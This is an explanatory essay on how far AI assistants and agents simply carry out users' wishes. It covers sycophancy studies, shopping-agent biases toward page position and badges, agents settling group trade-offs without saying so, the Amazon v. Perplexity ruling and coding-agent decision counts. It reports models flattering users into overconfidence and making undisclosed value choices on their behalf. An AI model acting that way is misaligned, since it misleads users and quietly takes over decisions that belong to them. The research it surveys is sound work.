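Averaged over all the hypotheses that people with the same starting evidence might have brought, this equals *p*(*h* | *d*₀), which is what they believed before, so as a group they have learned nothing. But each person keeps seeing evidence that fits their own hypothesis and becomes more confident in it. This happens even without wishful thinking, as long as the person mistakenly assumes that the chatbot's examples are independent of what they told it.

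They tested this on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had three rounds to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot instructed to confirm guesses might show 8-10-12 to someone who guessed "goes up by two". Among participants who saw random even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule, compared with 8.4 per cent of those using the confirming chatbot and 5.9 per cent of those using GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which sequences to show. That ordinary version raised participants' confidence about as much as versions designed to be sycophantic. The finding about confidence probably carries over to contested questions such as student debt, because it depends only on users treating a chatbot's arguments as independent of their own. The finding about discovery doesn't, since these questions have no hidden rule to find.

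This can harm other people. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 accounts of personal disputes in which an online community had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, eleven models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with either an agreeable model or a more critical one. Those who used the agreeable model rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better. The agreeable model mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the explanation.

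An AI system that agrees with a user can therefore change how strongly they hold a view without changing which side they take. That strength may determine whether the user apologizes to the other person in the quarrel.

### How often people hand over value judgments

In most of these experiments, users followed a script, but in *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used another Claude model to classify the conversations so that no researcher had to read them. One category, "value judgment distortion potential", covers users who delegate moral judgments to the model. In mild cases, the user occasionally asks for an opinion on values but makes the final judgment. In moderate cases, the user treats the model as the arbiter ("tell me if I'm a good person"), and in severe cases, the user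 systematically hands over moral judgment.

Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work, puts the rates at roughly 1 conversation in 70 for mild cases, 1 in 210 for moderate and 1 in 2,100 for severe, or about 2 per cent in total. The total is low partly because so many conversations are about software, where the question seldom comes up. Among conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 8 per cent showed moderate or severe potential to distort the user's values, beliefs or actions.

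In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked directly for a verdict and seldom disputed it. Anthropic concludes that people are "voluntarily ceding" their judgment and that Claude is not pushing them. This matters for assigning blame, but the model is still not a conduit, because a user who asks "am I wrong?" leaves the answer to its discretion, and a different model may answer differently. The study mainly measured the potential for harm, but it also found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. It found no case in which someone's value judgments had shifted, though its method could detect a shift only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation.

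Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6 per cent of conversations, users ask what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader judged Claude's replies excessively agreeable in 9 per cent of these conversations, rising to 25 per cent for relationships and 38 per cent for spirituality. The rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back, twice the rate when they did not. Anthropic reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, halved its predecessor's rate on relationships in a stress test built from conversations that had gone wrong before.

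## A shopping agent told to use its best judgment

Someone who asks a chatbot which fitness watch to buy can reconsider before buying one. A shopping agent with a payment card, given the same request, places the order. The agent decides whatever the request left open, and the buyer may not learn what it chose until the parcel arrives.

### Eight products and no requirements

Research on what these agents buy largely began with ACES, a mock online shop that Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). In each trial, the agent sees a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and puts one in the basket. The products come from real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The instruction says that the buyer has given no particular requirements and tells the agent to "use your best judgment about what would work well for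 a typical person".

Telling an agent to use its best judgment gives it discretion, and different models used that discretion differently. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one watch, the Fitbit Inspire, 45 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each bought it about 25 per cent of the time. The researchers ran 1,000 trials per category and shuffled the products' positions each time, so neither chance nor page layout explains the 20-point gap. The agents never bought some brands of stapler.

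The same models behaved almost identically when the instruction contained a requirement. The researchers asked for, among other things, a watch within a $25 budget, a pink stapler or Colgate toothpaste, and made sure that only one of the eight products qualified. The newest models they tested made no errors on budget or brand, and only Claude Sonnet 4 made any on colour, in 3.8 per cent of trials. The models are old now, but the comparison still shows that their choices diverged mainly when the user's instructions left more than one product acceptable.

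During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, which gave the researchers another, unplanned model swap. When they repeated some of their trials, the most frequently chosen office lamp was a different brand, and a slight lean towards the bottom row of the page had become a clear lean towards the top. A customer who typed the same request before and after the update could have received a different lamp.

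### What a place in the top row is worth

To find out what drove the choices, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 more pages per category, randomly varying each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and promotional badges. They then fitted a conditional logit, a standard model in the economics of consumer choice. It gives each product *j* a utility *U*ⱼ, which is a sum of contributions from its features, and assumes that

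P(agent picks *j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ),

where the sum runs over all eight products. The probability of picking a product is therefore proportional to exp(utility). "Utility" here summarises a pattern in the agent's choices and doesn't imply that the agent wants anything.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient for the top row was 1.224. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top therefore adds 1.224 to its utility. If the other seven products stay as they were, this multiplies the odds of the agent picking it by exp(1.224), or about 3.4. A product with a 10 per cent chance has odds of 1 to 9. After the move its odds are 3.4 to 9, a chance of about 27 per cent.

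The model can also express this advantage as money. Claude's coefficient for the logarithm of price was −1.623, so a seller who gains the top row can multiply the price by λ without losing sales as long as

1.224 − 1.623 ln λ = 0,

which gives λ ≈ 2.13. The top row was thus worth more than a doubling of the price. For GPT-4.1 it was worth a rise of 91 per cent, and for Gemini 17 per cent. The models also favoured different columns: GPT-4.1 the first, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right.

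Strong position effects remained when the researchers supplied the products as a plain text list, so errors in reading screenshots were not the only cause. The effect was still present in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), where the shopping agent picked the first option in 56.3 per cent of 14,976 trials, and in about 65 per cent when the products' other features gave it little basis for choosing. The shop decides which product appears first and can sell that position.

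Shops and sellers can influence the agent in other ways too. A shop's "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10 per cent to between 20 and 43 per cent, depending on the model. Allouah and colleagues also had a second AI system rewrite one seller's product title in each category, using only true features. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no detectable effect, but one raised a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases by 21.8 percentage points. So when the user leaves a choice open, the result may depend on shops and sellers with a financial interest in it, as well as on the developer's training.

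### Default attitudes to risk and price

Three studies from 2026 look at what models do when an instruction leaves a trade-off open, and the decisions they cover matter more than choosing a stapler.

In July, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured attitudes to financial risk. They told twelve models to pick one of two investment portfolios and described each only by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. The prompt did not say how much risk the investor would accept. The researchers summarised each model's choices with the formula

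*V* = μ − β(μ² + *s*²),

where μ is the expected return and *s* the standard deviation, both in per cent. A positive β means that the model gives up some return to avoid risk. All twelve models had a positive β, but the values ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011, a nearly fourfold spread.

That spread can change which portfolio an investor ends up with. Suppose portfolio A offers a return of 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and portfolio B offers 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. Under the formula, a model picks the safer A if its β is above roughly 0.0066 and the riskier B if it is below. Ministral 3, with a β of 0.0114, would put the investor's money in A, and Qwen 3 8B, with 0.0031, would put it in B, though neither would have misread the numbers.

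These values depend partly on how the figures are presented, so they don't establish each model's settled attitude to risk. When Buchanan and Foster gave the same figures in a compact table instead of sentences, Ministral's β fell to 0.0043, which would switch its choice in this example from A to B. Llama 3.1 8B went from clearly risk-averse to almost indifferent to risk, while other models changed much less. The models also had to answer in a single token, without reasoning first, so the results describe a first reaction rather than what an agent would do after working through someone's finances. The instability is still a concern for whether an agent acts as a conduit for its user, because an investor who pastes in a table isn't asking for a riskier portfolio.

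A developer or a customer with access to the model's weights can also set the model's risk attitude. Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 8B towards two target values of β, 0.0001 and 0.0045. On portfolios that were not in the training data, the retrained versions scored 0.00009 and 0.0046.

In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that browse websites. They built replicas of six sites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Google Flights, and gave four agents 14 everyday tasks such as buying headphones, renting a car and picking a restaurant. In some runs the instruction described the shopper's values or preferences. In 55 usable runs it named only the task, and in those runs the researchers identified two defaults, which they call frugality and conformity. The agents bought headphones at the 9th percentile of price on average,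 milk at the 28th and shoes at the 42nd. They also relied on star ratings and bestseller badges, particularly when price was not a clear guide.

These defaults will suit many shoppers, and someone who says only "buy milk" probably wants ordinary, inexpensive milk. The evidence for them is fairly thin, since 55 runs spread over 14 tasks and four agents leave few for any one product. Another language model had ranked the items on each page, and the agents often took the first one, so they may have seemed frugal partly because of where the cheap items were listed. Still, a shopper who would happily pay more for headphones that last can't tell that the agent looked mainly at the bottom of the price range.

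### Three friends and two restaurants

So far the agent has served one buyer, whose wishes it could in principle discover. Now suppose three friends ask an agent to book dinner, and each friend gives the same two restaurants a score out of ten.

| | Friend 1 | Friend 2 | Friend 3 | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Restaurant B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

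Restaurant A wins if the agent adds the scores, but B wins if it protects the worst-off friend by choosing the restaurant whose lowest score is highest. Both are long-established rules for group decisions, and there are others, such as multiplying the scores, which also favors B, by 216 to 162. So although the agent knows exactly how each friend feels about each restaurant, it can't work out where to book from that alone.

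*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested three recent models in August on a smaller version of this problem, with two users and five options. One experiment used random scores from 0 to 10, and the other used real ratings from pairs of people who had rated the same five films. Each experiment included 600 cases in which adding the scores and protecting the worse-off user gave different answers.

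When the prompt asked for a joint recommendation and did not say how to combine the scores, the models simply gave one in 93 to 98 per cent of these cases, without first asking the users which rule they wanted. Du also ran a version in which the users told the model to choose a reasonable method itself, and then the models always gave a recommendation. This is how often the recommendation matched the result of adding the scores:

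| Model | No method mentioned, random scores | No method mentioned, film ratings | Model told to choose, random scores | Model told to choose, film ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 55.6% | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 26.9% | 52.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 60.9% | 81.0% | 86.0% |

Nearly all the other recommendations matched the rule that protects the worse-off user. In one case, the two users gave option C scores of 1 and 9, and both gave option D a 4. When told to choose a method, GPT and Qwen recommended C, and Claude recommended D, so whether the first user was recommended an option they had scored 1 or 4 depended on which model the pair used.

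When Du named a rule, all three models applied it correctly in every one of 1,500 trials, so incompetence doesn't explain the differences. But the recommendations varied too much to justify calling GPT a utilitarian and Claude an egalitarian. GPT's share fell by 40 points between the random scores and the film ratings, and repeating an identical prompt changed the recommendation in 8 to 20 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A recommendation can also match a rule without the model having followed it. The figures do show that the users' scores left the decision open, and that the models usually made that decision without telling anyone there was one to make.

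Du's cases are simpler than real ones, since friends rarely give numerical scores. Even when they do, one person's 2 may mean mild boredom while another's means they can't eat anything on the menu, and adding the scores treats the two as the same. An agent working from a chat thread would have to decide how strong each objection was before it could apply any rule.

### Which of these choices involve values

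Favouring a position on the screen is arbitrary. No buyer wants a lamp because it was in the top row, and no principle recommends buying it for that reason. The bias is sometimes harmless. Buchanan and Foster showed seven models the same pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same slot both times. The models never did this when one portfolio was plainly better. They did it in 14 per cent of pairs when higher return came with higher risk, and in 42 per cent when the two were about equally good by the model's own standard. Breaking a near-tie by position costs the investor very little. In the ACES shop, however, position could outweigh a large difference in price, and there the bias costs the buyer money and favours whichever seller has the better spot. The buyer would call that a mistake rather than say that the agent has the wrong values.

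Trading price against quality is a preference. Reasonable buyers differ about it, so it is value-laden in the broad sense used so far, but in an ordinary purchase the competing interests all belong to the buyer, who is the authority on the right answer. If the agent buys cheap headphones for someone who would have paid for better ones, it has guessed wrong, and the buyer can say so. Appetite for financial risk is similar as long as the money is the investor's own, but it is no longer merely a preference when the savings also have to support a partner or children.

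Choosing whose dissatisfaction counts is a value judgment in a stricter sense. Friend 3 can report how much they dislike restaurant A, but no fact about anyone's tastes determines whether making two people very happy justifies making one unhappy. Anyone who defends booking A or B has to appeal to a view about fairness. An agent that knew a single buyer perfectly could usually make the right purchase, but an agent that knew all three friends perfectly would still have to act on one view of fairness or another.

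A default can move from one category to another as more people use it. A single shopper's agent that favours well-known brands is acting on a guess about that shopper. If millions of people use the same agent and it never buys from two of the eight stapler makers, the default also affects people who never gave the agent an instruction.

### Whether a more detailed instruction removes the problem

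A defender of the conduit view can reply that all these experiments used vague instructions, and that a user who cares about price, risk or fairness should say so. Considerable evidence supports this reply. The ACES agents almost always respected a stated budget or brand, and Du's models applied a named rule without error. When Allouah and colleagues added a short instruction to ignore position and said that the user was price sensitive, Claude Sonnet 4's price coefficient more than tripled. A place in the top row had been enough to offset a doubling of the price, but now offset a rise of only about 11 per cent. The shop's "Overall Pick" badge no longer had a measurable effect on Claude or GPT-4.1.

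But when the researchers used only the instruction to ignore position, it made no significant difference to either of those models' position effects. A user can expect the agent to meet a stated requirement about the product, but apparently can't remove a bias just by telling the agent to ignore it. Besides, few shoppers would think to mention the page layout.

Stating a value is also less effective than stating a requirement. Gebreegziabher and colleagues told agents that the shopper valued frugality and sent them to buy headphones. The agents consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge and described it as the frugal option, even when comparable pairs on the page were cheaper. They had to decide which pair counted as frugal, and the badge gave them an easy way to do so. An instruction to buy the cheapest pair with at least four stars would have left them less room to do this,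 but the shopper would have had to work out in advance what frugality meant for headphones.

People often leave such things implicit. *EComAgentBench* (2026), a test of shopping agents, includes requirements that the shopper's request only implies. Averaged over seven models, accuracy was 51.8 per cent when the request left at most one requirement implicit, 36.1 per cent with two and 27.2 per cent with three or more. Accuracy depended much more on the number of implicit requirements than on the total number. These tasks have correct answers, so the errors are misinterpretations rather than uses of discretion. The results support the advice to be explicit and show how poorly agents infer what users leave out.

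Some details are missing from a user's instruction because the user hasn't formed a preference yet. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people construct their preferences instead of only asking for them. In one of its transcripts, GPT-5.2 asks a simulated H&M customer about sleeves and colour, and the customer is flexible about both. The agent leaves both unspecified when it writes up the request, then proposes to start searching. Telling this customer to write a better instruction would not help much, because they may need to see a few dresses before they have anything to add.

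The reply also weakens the defence, which was supposed to cover ordinary requests as people make them. If one extra sentence changes what the agent buys, the original request did not determine the purchase.

In a group, someone also has to write the extra sentence. Suppose Friend 1 types "add up our scores and book the winner". The agent will apply the rule correctly and book restaurant A, acting on this point as a conduit for Friend 1. But Friend 1 will have made the value judgment for the other two, and Friend 3 might have objected to both the rule and the restaurant.

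## Amazon v. Perplexity: an appeals court calls a shopping agent a tool

Amazon wanted to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of Amazon customers' accounts. Perplexity replied that those customers were doing their own shopping with a new kind of browser. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity and called the agent a tool. The ruling does not endorse the conduit defence, because the judges were answering a different question.

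### How Comet shops

Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. It works like any other browser, except that it includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out how the court understood the system. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find a fitness watch on Amazon:

1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
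2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser carries out the instructions and requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. They send instructions about where to go next to the user's computer, which makes every connection. The judges concluded that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it relies on both the user's direction and the servers' instructions (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*).

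### The lawsuit and the injunction

PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises Amazon's allegations about what happened before the lawsuit. Amazon told Perplexity that AI agents had to identify themselves in its store and that Comet's agent was not allowed there. A Perplexity representative replied that Comet was not "agentic". Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and it alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update designed to get round it.

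Amazon sued in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law of 1986. To win, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. It made a parallel claim under a Californian statute.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that depends partly on whether the plaintiff is likely to win the case. The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold about a week later while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

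### The case for Amazon

Amazon had a good precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which involved a company that reached Facebook through the accounts of users who had willingly shared their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could revoke the company's access despite the users' permission, and that the company broke the law by continuing after a cease-and-desist letter. Perplexity also had its customers' permission, but Amazon had repeatedly and explicitly refused permission. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes the complaint's argument that a trespass involving "code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful.

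Amazon also argued that the Assistant does much more than display pages, and it could cite Perplexity's own descriptions. Perplexity had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper. When Amazon sued, Perplexity complained in a blog post, quoted by Customer Experience Dive, that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". The comparison to hired labor fit poorly with Perplexity's later argument that only its users were entering the store, because an employee sent to a shop walks in personally and chooses between brands if the employer hasn't named one.

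The last question is who can prevent harm. In its later petition for rehearing, quoted by MLex (2026), Amazon warned of agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences" and argued that website owners are best placed to guard against them. Owners can hardly do so if agents look like ordinary customers.

### The case for Perplexity

Perplexity's main argument was that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout without anyone saying that Apple itself has accessed the store.

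The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Mozilla and three other organisations supported Perplexity. The judges found the technical account in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) consistent with both companies' descriptions of their systems, which made it hard for Amazon to portray Perplexity's servers as intruders. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also filed a brief urging the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

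The CFAA is a criminal statute as well as a ground for civil suits, so a wider worry was that reading it to make the Assistant's visits illegal might also make criminals of the shoppers who sent it.

The Safari comparison is fair as a description of the Assistant's access, but it is a poor description of how the Assistant chooses products. Safari fills in an address the user saved earlier. If the user asks for "a good fitness watch", the Assistant has to pick one the user never specified. Rijo notes that the judges did not decide whether the comparison held.

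In much of their commercial dispute, Amazon and Perplexity objected to each other's influence over what people buy. Perplexity accused Amazon of bombarding shoppers with advertising, and Amazon complained that agents deprive customers of its personalised shopping pages. The court had no reason under the CFAA to consider either company's influence.

### How the court reached the user

Judge Milan Smith's opinion of 4 August 2026 is best read as two steps, because the famous phrase belongs only to the first.

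The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. However advanced the Assistant is, the court wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes this passage and the definition of "person" the court relied on, which covers companies and corporations as well as individuals. The court's reasoning therefore excludes the Assistant but not Perplexity, which is a corporation, and calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle who used it to access Amazon's computers.

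At the second step, the court decided who had accessed Amazon's servers. Following the Supreme Court in *Van Buren v. United States*, the judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions, and the court held that this alone did not amount to entering Amazon's servers. The user's browser entered them, so the user had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The court distinguished *Power Ventures* on the same ground.

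The court found further support in the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. It also thought an injunction would "impair consumer choice", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

The reasoning is persuasive for the federal statute but weaker for the Californian one, which also covers a person who *causes* unauthorised access. The judges accepted that the state law might define access more broadly but held that the two claims must succeed or fail together. Yet a company can cause unauthorised access without gaining access itself. Perplexity's servers sent the browser instructions on where to go, which seems at least to have contributed to causing the access that followed.

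The location of the browser helped Perplexity more than the word "tool" did. If Perplexity had run the whole browser on its own servers and sent the user only a picture of the screen, the Assistant would have been just as much a tool. But Perplexity's machines would have been contacting Amazon's, and the second step would have been much harder to defend.

### What the judges left open

The court kept its decision narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," it wrote. The holding covers access under the CFAA, on the record before the court, and the California claim failed for the same reason. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, such as tort claims (civil claims for harm). The ruling was not a final judgment on hacking either, because the appeal concerned only Amazon's likelihood of success, and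 the case went back to the district court.

A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. This could hurt shoppers. If the user is the one who accesses the site, the user may also be the one who breaks its rules, even after typing only a few words and not knowing how the agent would get in.

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, arguing that the panel had failed to defer to the lower court's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. The court denied the request on 10 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon alleges that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts something the company told the judges. If true, this could matter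 a good deal, because the court limited its holding to the record before it, and the holding may not stand if that record was wrong.

Amazon had meanwhile begun blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice that access by an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The wording treats the agent as the visitor and the customer as the person bound by the rules.

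Eric Goldman, a law professor who hosts the blog where McCarthy published his analysis, reads the opinion as an invitation to examine exactly what a provider does to help its users. If the provider crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line", he writes, it will become the legally relevant actor.

Goldman places the ruling between two older cases. In *Cablevision*, the company ran a recording service on its own equipment, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. As Goldman understands the murky facts of *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for grabbing scarce tickets and kept helping them afterwards, for instance by relaying their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Perplexity resembles Cablevision in that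 its customers start the process. But it also sends instructions throughout each task and, if Amazon's allegation is right, rewrote its software to get past a barrier, which is closer to what RMG did.

Even if courts made Goldman's line clear, it might not separate conduits from systems with discretion. A provider that relays a ticket broker's request through another address gives substantial help, but the broker still chooses the ticket. Another provider could do nothing to evade a site's defences while its model picks every product. Courts could reasonably hold the first provider responsible for access and not the second, even though only the second provider's system makes choices for its users.

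### A contract nobody read

American law called such programs tools long before *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, makes electronic contracts enforceable. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to electronic records without human review. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no one knew what the programs were doing or saw the terms.

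The drafters explained in an official comment that an electronic agent is a tool of the person who uses it, and that this person is generally responsible for the results because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". But they anticipated that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", by learning from experience, changing their own instructions or devising new ones. If so, courts could interpret the definition to take account of those abilities.

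Today's shopping agents don't fit neatly into either description, and a court could plausibly apply either one. The comment starts with a program that can do only what its programmers specified in advance, such as reordering printer paper when stocks fall below ten boxes. Claude Sonnet 4's habit of favouring the top row of a shop page emerged from training, not from a rule that someone wrote. A language model also works out new steps as it goes, which sounds like devising instructions, although it doesn't usually retrain itself while shopping.

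For an ordinary purchase, it may not matter whether the buyer chose the product, because there are good reasons to bind the buyer either way. The seller can't see what the buyer told the agent and needs to know that the order is real. The buyer decided to use the agent and can stop using it. A rule that binds buyers is useful because it holds them to terms they never saw, so it would be odd to cite it as evidence that they chose those terms.

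### Screening by rote and taking part in a decision

Under a third legal test, courts come much closer to considering who made the choice. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination.

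Workday was not the employer, so Mobley had to explain why the law should apply to it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in northern California, rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency. But she allowed him to argue that it was the employers' agent in the legal sense, a party to whom they had delegated part of their own job, in this case sorting applicants. This mattered because Mobley alleged that the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than "simply implementing in a rote way" the criteria that employers had set.

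If a hospital tells its software to reject applicants without a nursing licence, the hospital has set the criterion and the software only applies it. But if the hospital asks for the twenty most promising nurses, somebody or something still has to decide what counts as promising. The same difference exists between asking a shopping agent to buy the only watch under $25 and asking it to buy whatever would suit "a typical person".

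At that stage a judge assumes that a complaint's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so the decision did not establish that Workday's software discriminates, or even that it works as Mobley says. Workday denies discriminating and says that its customers make the hiring decisions. In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged forty and over. Workday had objected that employers use its products in different ways, but she held that the applicants still shared a central question, whether Workday's recommendation system put older people at a disadvantage.

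Treating Workday as a participant, as *Mobley* does, does not excuse the employers, who may be liable alongside it. Nor does it make the software a legal person, since the possible defendant is Workday, which supplies it. A court can therefore recognise that software took part in a decision and still regard it as a tool.

The rote test was designed for the delegation of hiring, and it doesn't establish that a company whose agent picks a lamp owes the buyer anything. Many instructions are also rote in one part and open in another. If a user asks for a pink stapler and three of the staplers on sale are pink, the user has chosen the color, but the agent chooses among the three. The test therefore has to be applied to each choice, not to the agent as a whole.

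### Who entered and who chose

The Ninth Circuit decided who had entered Amazon's site, and its answer could be right even if the Assistant picked everything in the basket. Similarly, a driver who follows a navigation app onto a toll road has entered that road and owes the toll, even though the app picked the route. If the app's routing treats ten minutes as worth more than four pounds, owing the toll doesn't show that the driver made that trade-off.

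If Perplexity replaced the model on its servers, the same request might lead to a different watch, much as Google's update to Gemini changed which office lamp it bought most often. The user's browser would still make every connection to Amazon, so the court's reasoning would still treat the user as the one who accessed the site. Moving the browser to Perplexity's servers would put that legal answer in doubt, even though the choices would stay the same. A ruling on who is answerable for access therefore isn't evidence of who made the choices.

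## Coding agents: who makes the decisions in a working session

Coding agents read a programmer's files, edit them and run commands until they finish what the programmer asked for. Each session leaves a transcript of the user's prompts and the agent's actions, so researchers can study who made the choices, a question the Ninth Circuit did not have to answer. Anthropic tried to count those choices for Claude Code, its own coding agent, in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

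### Counting decisions

Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and listed the meaningful decisions in it. It sorted them into planning decisions about what to do (the goal, the general approach and what counts as done) and execution decisions about how to do it (such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude.

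On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. This summarises the averages fairly but leaves out the 30 per cent of planning decisions that the classifier attributed to Claude. Some of those may have been about what counts as finished, which is close to deciding the goal.

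Anthropic also counted actions, such as reading a file or running a command. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average. That average was about eight when the user made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions. In about 2 per cent of sessions, it was over 100.

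The percentages give every decision the same weight, so they don't show who made the important ones. If an agent makes eight of ten execution decisions, seven may be about file names and the eighth about whether to store people's medical details in plain text.

The percentages themselves may also be unreliable. Anthropic studied its own product, has a commercial interest in finding that customers stay in charge, and used one Claude model to judge the work of others. It reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on "the majority of sessions", which is a modest standard. It did not use human labels as a benchmark because the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

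The count probably misses many of the agent's decisions, because readers can't tell from code where its author had a choice. A program that computes the volume of a sphere, for example, will do something with a negative radius even if the user's instruction didn't cover that case. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, built 40 small programming tasks that each left one such question open. Three models wrote 600 sets of tests for them, and 42.7 per cent of the sets contained no test that could tell the two possible answers apart. When Mitsui had a model review the finished work for possible departures from the user's intention, only 4 of 30 reviews named the open question. A classifier reading a long transcript probably misses many such choices too, since even a reviewer looking for them usually did. Most of the missed choices would be the agent's, so the user's true share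 of execution decisions may be below 20 per cent.

Anthropic also left out non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. In this kind of use, a script or another program starts Claude Code and nobody converses with it. Users therefore probably make fewer execution decisions, although whoever wrote the script may have specified the task in detail.

### Longer turns and fewer approvals

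An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the user base doubled.

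The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks. If so, how long an agent runs depends partly on its users' habits, and the same model can have more autonomy with one user than with another.

Experienced users also supervised Claude Code differently. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any individual action in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had reached 750. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent among new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving every step and instead watch the work and intervene when something looks wrong. This is plausible, though people who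 stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the others at the start.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check on Anthropic's findings, using almost 18,000 sessions, mostly with Claude Code, from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns, much less often than Anthropic had found. Users interrupted the agent or pushed back against its work on about half of their prompts.

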